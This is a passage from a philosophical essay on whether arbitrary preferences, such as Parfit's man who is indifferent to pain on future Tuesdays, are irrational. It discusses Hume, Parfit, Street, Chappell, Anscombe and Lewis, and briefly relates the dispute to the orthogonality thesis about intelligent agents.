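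This probably doesn't make him irrational. If he can foresee on Monday that he will pay to undo the change, he can keep his dollar or insist on a booking that he can't cancel. The pump works only if he ignores what he knows about himself. One could add an axiom that forbids foreseeable reversals, but then Subira would also count as irrational, as would the many people who rush to see a film on its first night but would have advised themselves a month earlier to wait for better seats.

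Another suggestion is that Parfit's man has a reason on Monday to prevent Tuesday's pain because he will have one on Tuesday. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring*, asks whether future reasons give everyone reasons now, or only people who already care about that part of their future. Parfit's man doesn't care about his future Tuesdays. Requiring him to care would go beyond consistency, because he would have to give weight on Monday to a desire he doesn't yet have.

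Someone can also have a strange attitude to the calendar without his preferences ever reversing. Podgorski's Garfield hates pain on Mondays, whether past, present or future. He would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on a Monday, and is relieved to learn that a forgotten childhood accident happened on a Tuesday. Suppose the operation causes 1 unit of pain with anaesthetic and 10 without, and he counts each unit of Monday pain twenty times. Then the Monday operation has a utility of −20 and the Tuesday operation has a utility of −10, and he ranks them the same way on every day of the week. Nobody can pump money out of him by waiting for his preferences to change, but they seem almost as strange as those of Parfit's man.

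### Hume and Parfit

David Hume would find no fault with either man's preferences. He thought reasoning is only about what is true or false, and a desire can't be false. A desire can be unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't achieve her end. Parfit's man makes neither mistake. He knows all the relevant facts, and if he wants to avoid pain on every future day except Tuesdays, booking the operation for Tuesday is the right way to do that. Parfit accepts that this follows from the view he is attacking. If no desire is irrational and it is rational to do whatever best fulfils one's desires, it could be rational to do anything.

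Parfit answers that there are reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing. A person's reason for reading a book is usually something about the book, such as its wit, rather than the mere fact that she wants to read it. A desire is open to rational criticism when nothing about its object is worth wanting. The man prefers agony on Tuesday to mild pain on Wednesday only because the agony will be on a Tuesday, and Parfit thinks this is no reason at all.

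Parfit's criticism allows for many eccentric preferences. He thinks it cannot be irrational to love cold showers or to hate the sound of squeaking chalk. He even approves of a whim Thomas Nagel imagined, the desire that there should be parsley on the moon. The criticism applies mainly to preferences between pains or between pleasures. Even there, someone can have a good reason to choose the worse of two pains, perhaps as a penance or to make himself tougher, but the Tuesday man has no such reason.

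Because the man is so bizarre, Parfit compares him with two more ordinary people. One cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about anything later. He would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months' time, which he counts as one and a half weeks, over two weeks of pain in 11 months' time. The other gives generously to flood victims who live less than a mile from his home, but nothing to those who live a mile and a quarter away. The first man's preferences will reverse two months later, when both pains are less than a year away and he prefers the shorter one, but the second man's need never reverse. Parfit criticises both men because their concern depends on a "purely positional" property and draws an arbitrary line.

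#### Whether arbitrariness is irrational

A preference can depend on position without being arbitrary. The dinner guest who took the second-largest slice cared about its rank because she thought it greedy to take the largest. Podgorski points out that people care about many features of a pain besides how it feels. A parent minds her own child's pain more than a stranger's, although whose pain it is doesn't change how it feels.

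So Parfit's argument depends on the charge of arbitrariness. Podgorski reconstructs it as the claim that a rational agent's preferences don't respond to arbitrary differences, where a difference is arbitrary if it gives no reason to prefer one thing to another. This does not condemn someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla ice cream. She likes the taste of chocolate more, and that is a reason for her to choose it. But there are several ways to resist the argument:

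- Hume's followers deny that there are reasons for basic preferences at all.
- Lowry and Peterson (2011) allow that there are such reasons but think that some grounds for a desire are neutral, so one may have the desire without a reason for it.
- Others think that desires create reasons. If it is good for people to get what they want, then it is in one way better for Garfield that his pain falls on a Tuesday, because that is what he wants.

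The third reply seems circular, since Garfield's original preference can't rest on a reason that the preference itself created. Podgorski suggests that Garfield might start with an arbitrary preference and later keep it for his own welfare. This defence works less well for Parfit's man. Some philosophers think that satisfying a desire benefits a person only if she still has the desire when it is satisfied. When Tuesday comes, Garfield still wants his pain to be on a Tuesday, but Parfit's man would desperately wish he had chosen Wednesday.

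Podgorski concludes that calling both men imprudent adds little to the charge that their preferences are arbitrary. Few people think that rationality requires people to pursue only their own interests, and Parfit argues at length that it doesn't. One of his examples is a man who rationally chooses a painful death to save several strangers. If people may care about things besides their own good, a critic needs a further argument to show that the day of the week can't be one of them.

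The philosopher Meghan Sullivan describes the ban on arbitrary preferences as an elementary requirement of consistency. Podgorski disagrees, and he seems right. Circular preferences conflict with one another, but an arbitrary preference for apples over oranges conflicts with nothing. Parfit's criticism therefore concerns substantive rationality, and it has the same form as Broome's requirements of indifference. For Parfit, two equally bad pains on different days are equally undesirable, whatever else a person wants.

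Podgorski leaves readers to choose between two conclusions. Perhaps the case against Garfield is weaker than it feels, because it requires us to reject several popular theories about reasons. Or perhaps Garfield is so obviously irrational that we should reject those theories, as Parfit would.

### A man who doesn't suffer on Tuesdays

Sharon Street defended the man in a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. Richard Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, sets out her argument and replies to it. Street distinguishes two versions of the story. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight, as in Parfit's. His earlier selves then plot to make his Tuesday self suffer, while the Tuesday self tries to stop them. It is almost as if a different person took over his body once a week, so it is unclear whether his Monday self is irrational or is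 wronging someone.

In the other, he is indifferent to Tuesday pain even while he feels it. This man, whom Street calls Indy, has a regular psychological cycle, perhaps because of some odd evolutionary history. On Tuesdays he can observe his pain as calmly as a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. When we imagine Indy in detail, his willingness to have operations on Tuesdays looks quite sensible.

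Chappell objects that Indy's preferences may not be about Tuesdays. If we locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded his pain. His Tuesday pains feel different from his other pains, so he may just prefer to have pain when it won't make him suffer, which is an ordinary preference. The case can test whether it is irrational to care about the day as such only if the experiences are the same on Tuesdays as on other days.

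Chappell therefore imagines a man, Indy, whose psychology is the same all week and whose indifference depends on his belief that a day is a Tuesday. If someone tricks him into thinking that it is Wednesday, his pain is as agonising as it would be on any other day. We let Indy choose between intense suffering on Tuesday, after we have convinced him that it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays, he must choose the intense suffering, but then he no longer seems sensible. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he wasn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays after all.

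| | Does he suffer on Tuesday? | Do his preferences change on Tuesday? |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit's man | yes | yes |
| Indy | no | no |
| Chappell's man | yes, if he thinks it is another day | no |

This shows that Indy can't make Parfit's man look reasonable, because Parfit had already ruled out a case like Indy's by stipulating that his man minds his pain normally on Tuesdays. But Chappell has no separate argument that his own man is irrational, only the intuition that he is. A Humean can agree that this man will suffer terribly and that hardly anyone would want to be like him, and still deny that he has made a mistake in reasoning. Street's defence does suggest a reason to be careful with the intuition, which is that readers may tacitly assume the man suffers more, or less, than the story says. One reader of Chappell's post admitted that they had assumed the Buddhist version of the man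 all along.

### A saucer of mud

Hume, Parfit and Street all assume that someone could have the preference. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe argued that there are limits on what a person can intelligibly want. She imagined a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. If he adds that he doesn't want it for anything, and that nothing about it seems good to him, we no longer understand what he means by "want". Bond (1981), in *On Desiring the Desirable*, quotes her condition that a man must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good". He may be wrong to think that the mud has the good feature, but that feature must really be a form of good.

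In *Goodness and Desire*, Boyle and Lavin (2010) trace this view from Aristotle through Aquinas and Kant to Anscombe and Donald Davidson, and note that it has been vigorously criticized in recent decades. One objection is that "I want a saucer of mud" puzzles us mainly because it leaves unclear what having the mud would involve. If the man says he wants someone to bring him a saucer of mud and put it on his desk, we know exactly what would satisfy him, even if we can't see the appeal.

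If "good" only means "something he wants", anyone can meet the condition, just as anyone can satisfy transitivity if we may redescribe the outcomes. Yao (2017), in *The Undesirable & the Adesirable*, argues that the condition must therefore be a substantive restriction on how people see the things they desire. She accepts that there are such restrictions but denies that we always desire what seems good to us. On her account, a motive is intelligible in the relevant sense if we can respond to it with attitudes such as resentment or gratitude.

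Even a substantive version doesn't clearly exclude the Tuesday man. Everything he wants makes sense, since relief from pain on a Wednesday is clearly good. He is strange because he lacks a desire, and Anscombe's condition doesn't require people to want every good thing they can see. The condition applies more directly to another of Parfit's examples, a man who simply wants to be in great pain at some future time, though he will hate it and get nothing from it. Parfit calls this desire irrational, but on Anscombe's view it is hard to see how it could be a desire at all.

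### Desires that an interpreter may ascribe

Davidson argued that we can't work out what a stranger believes and wants without assuming that she is mostly consistent, mostly right about her surroundings, and drawn to things we can recognise as worth wanting. This is his principle of charity. According to Stalnaker's *Lewis on Intentionality*, David Lewis's work on the subject began as a response to Davidson.

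In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), David Lewis shows why consistency isn't enough. He represents a person's mind by two functions: C, which gives each possible world a probability, and V, which gives it a value. The two functions fit the person if, after any evidence, she does what has the highest expected value. Two worlds can differ only in the fate of distant strangers she will never hear of, so that she has the same evidence and behaves the same way in both.

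| | C and V on an ordinary reading | C and V on a perverse reading |
|---|---|---|
| The strangers flourish | 0.9 and 10 | 0.1 and −10 |
| The strangers live in agony | 0.1 and −10 | 0.9 and 10 |

The two worlds contribute 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 to her expected value on the ordinary reading, and also 8 on the perverse reading, where she expects the agony and is glad of it. Both readings therefore fit everything she does and would do. Mr Smith's bets were ambiguous in a similar way, but here the ambiguity extends to whether someone is kind or cruel.

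Lewis concludes that the correct interpretation of a person must also give her attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who has lived her life. These attitudes should concern fairly natural properties, meaning properties whose instances really resemble one another. For example, we should take people to want a long life, not to want a long life unless they were born on a Monday, and in that case a life that lasts an even number of weeks.

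#### A presumption that behaviour can defeat

This is only a presumption. Lewis explains it with an example from Saul Kripke. "Quaddition" gives the same results as addition for small numbers, but the answer is always 5 if one of the numbers is above a certain limit. If a pupil has never worked with numbers that large, her answers fit both operations. Lewis thinks that she is adding, because addition is the more natural operation and so the default interpretation. But she could decide to tease philosophers by quadding from now on, and she would then have done something that doesn't fit the ordinary interpretation.

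By this standard, Parfit's man can have his preference. He schedules agony for Tuesdays, pays to do so, and can explain what he is doing. An interpreter would first look for a more ordinary explanation, such as a belief that Tuesday's surgeon is gentler. But Parfit stipulates that there isn't one, so the presumption in favor of one no longer applies.

Lewis thinks that charity is part of what makes it true that a person has one desire and not another, rather than a method for guessing at facts about the mind that are already settled. His principle therefore limits what people can prefer, and not only what we can recognise as a preference. Suppose someone was born on a Thursday, has never thought about Mondays, and is in no state that fits the bizarre desire about being born on a Monday better than the ordinary one. Then she wants a long life, and there is no hidden fact about her desires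 that we might have missed. The limit is weak, though, because a person can want almost anything if something about her counts in favour of that interpretation.

A realist who thinks that desires are definite inner states, whatever an interpreter would say about them, will accept at most the limit on recognition. She then has to explain what makes one of those states a desire for a long life and not for its Monday variant. Anscombe presents her condition as part of the concept of wanting, so it also goes beyond recognition. But suppose a man guards his saucer of mud, refuses large sums for it and grieves when it dries out. Even if we call this a compulsion instead of a desire, a decision theorist trying to predict what he will do would still need a utility function that ranks the mud highly.

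### How far decision theorists accept a limit

Most decision theorists don't limit the content of preferences, and Schwarz explicitly defends not doing so. Broome, with his requirements of indifference, is the main exception. Economists who restrict utility functions to material goods or use exponential discounting do so to simplify their models. Some economists also mean by "rational" only that an agent's behaviour fits a certain pattern, so they have no grounds for criticising the Tuesday man.

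Theorists more often limit the content of preferences when they apply the theory to a particular person, as when Baccelli and Mongin appeal to charity in the traveller's case. But charity doesn't always settle how to interpret someone. Herb, the investor with circular preferences, has either ordinary desires that conflict or peculiar desires that don't. To be charitable, we should interpret him as consistent and as having sensible aims, but we can't do both. We may be able to decide between the two interpretations from what Herb says about his aims, but not from the axioms.

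The dispute between Hume and Parfit also affects what we should expect of very intelligent agents. The orthogonality thesis says that almost any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence. A forum post, *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, argues that a fully rational Tuesday man would come to care about his pains equally on all days, and applies the same reasoning to a being vastly more intelligent than any human. The argument assumes that Parfit is right about the man and that greater intelligence brings this kind of rationality with it. Someone could satisfy all the axioms and plan brilliantly but still fail to see, or to care, that a pain falling on a Tuesday is no reason to be indifferent to it.

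The positions differ in how they treat a man whose utility is the number of odd-numbered days on which he owns a saucer of mud. Over any finite period, this function satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Hume would object only if the man had a false belief, for example that the mud cured his headaches. Parfit's view is less clear, because owning mud on odd days could be a whim, like wanting parsley on the moon, and doesn't involve choosing the worse of two pains. Anscombe would ask what the man sees in it, and might accept the answer that he enjoys the rhythm. Lewis would require some sign that the man wants the mud only on odd days, such as renting out the saucer for a penny on even days and refusing every offer on odd ones.
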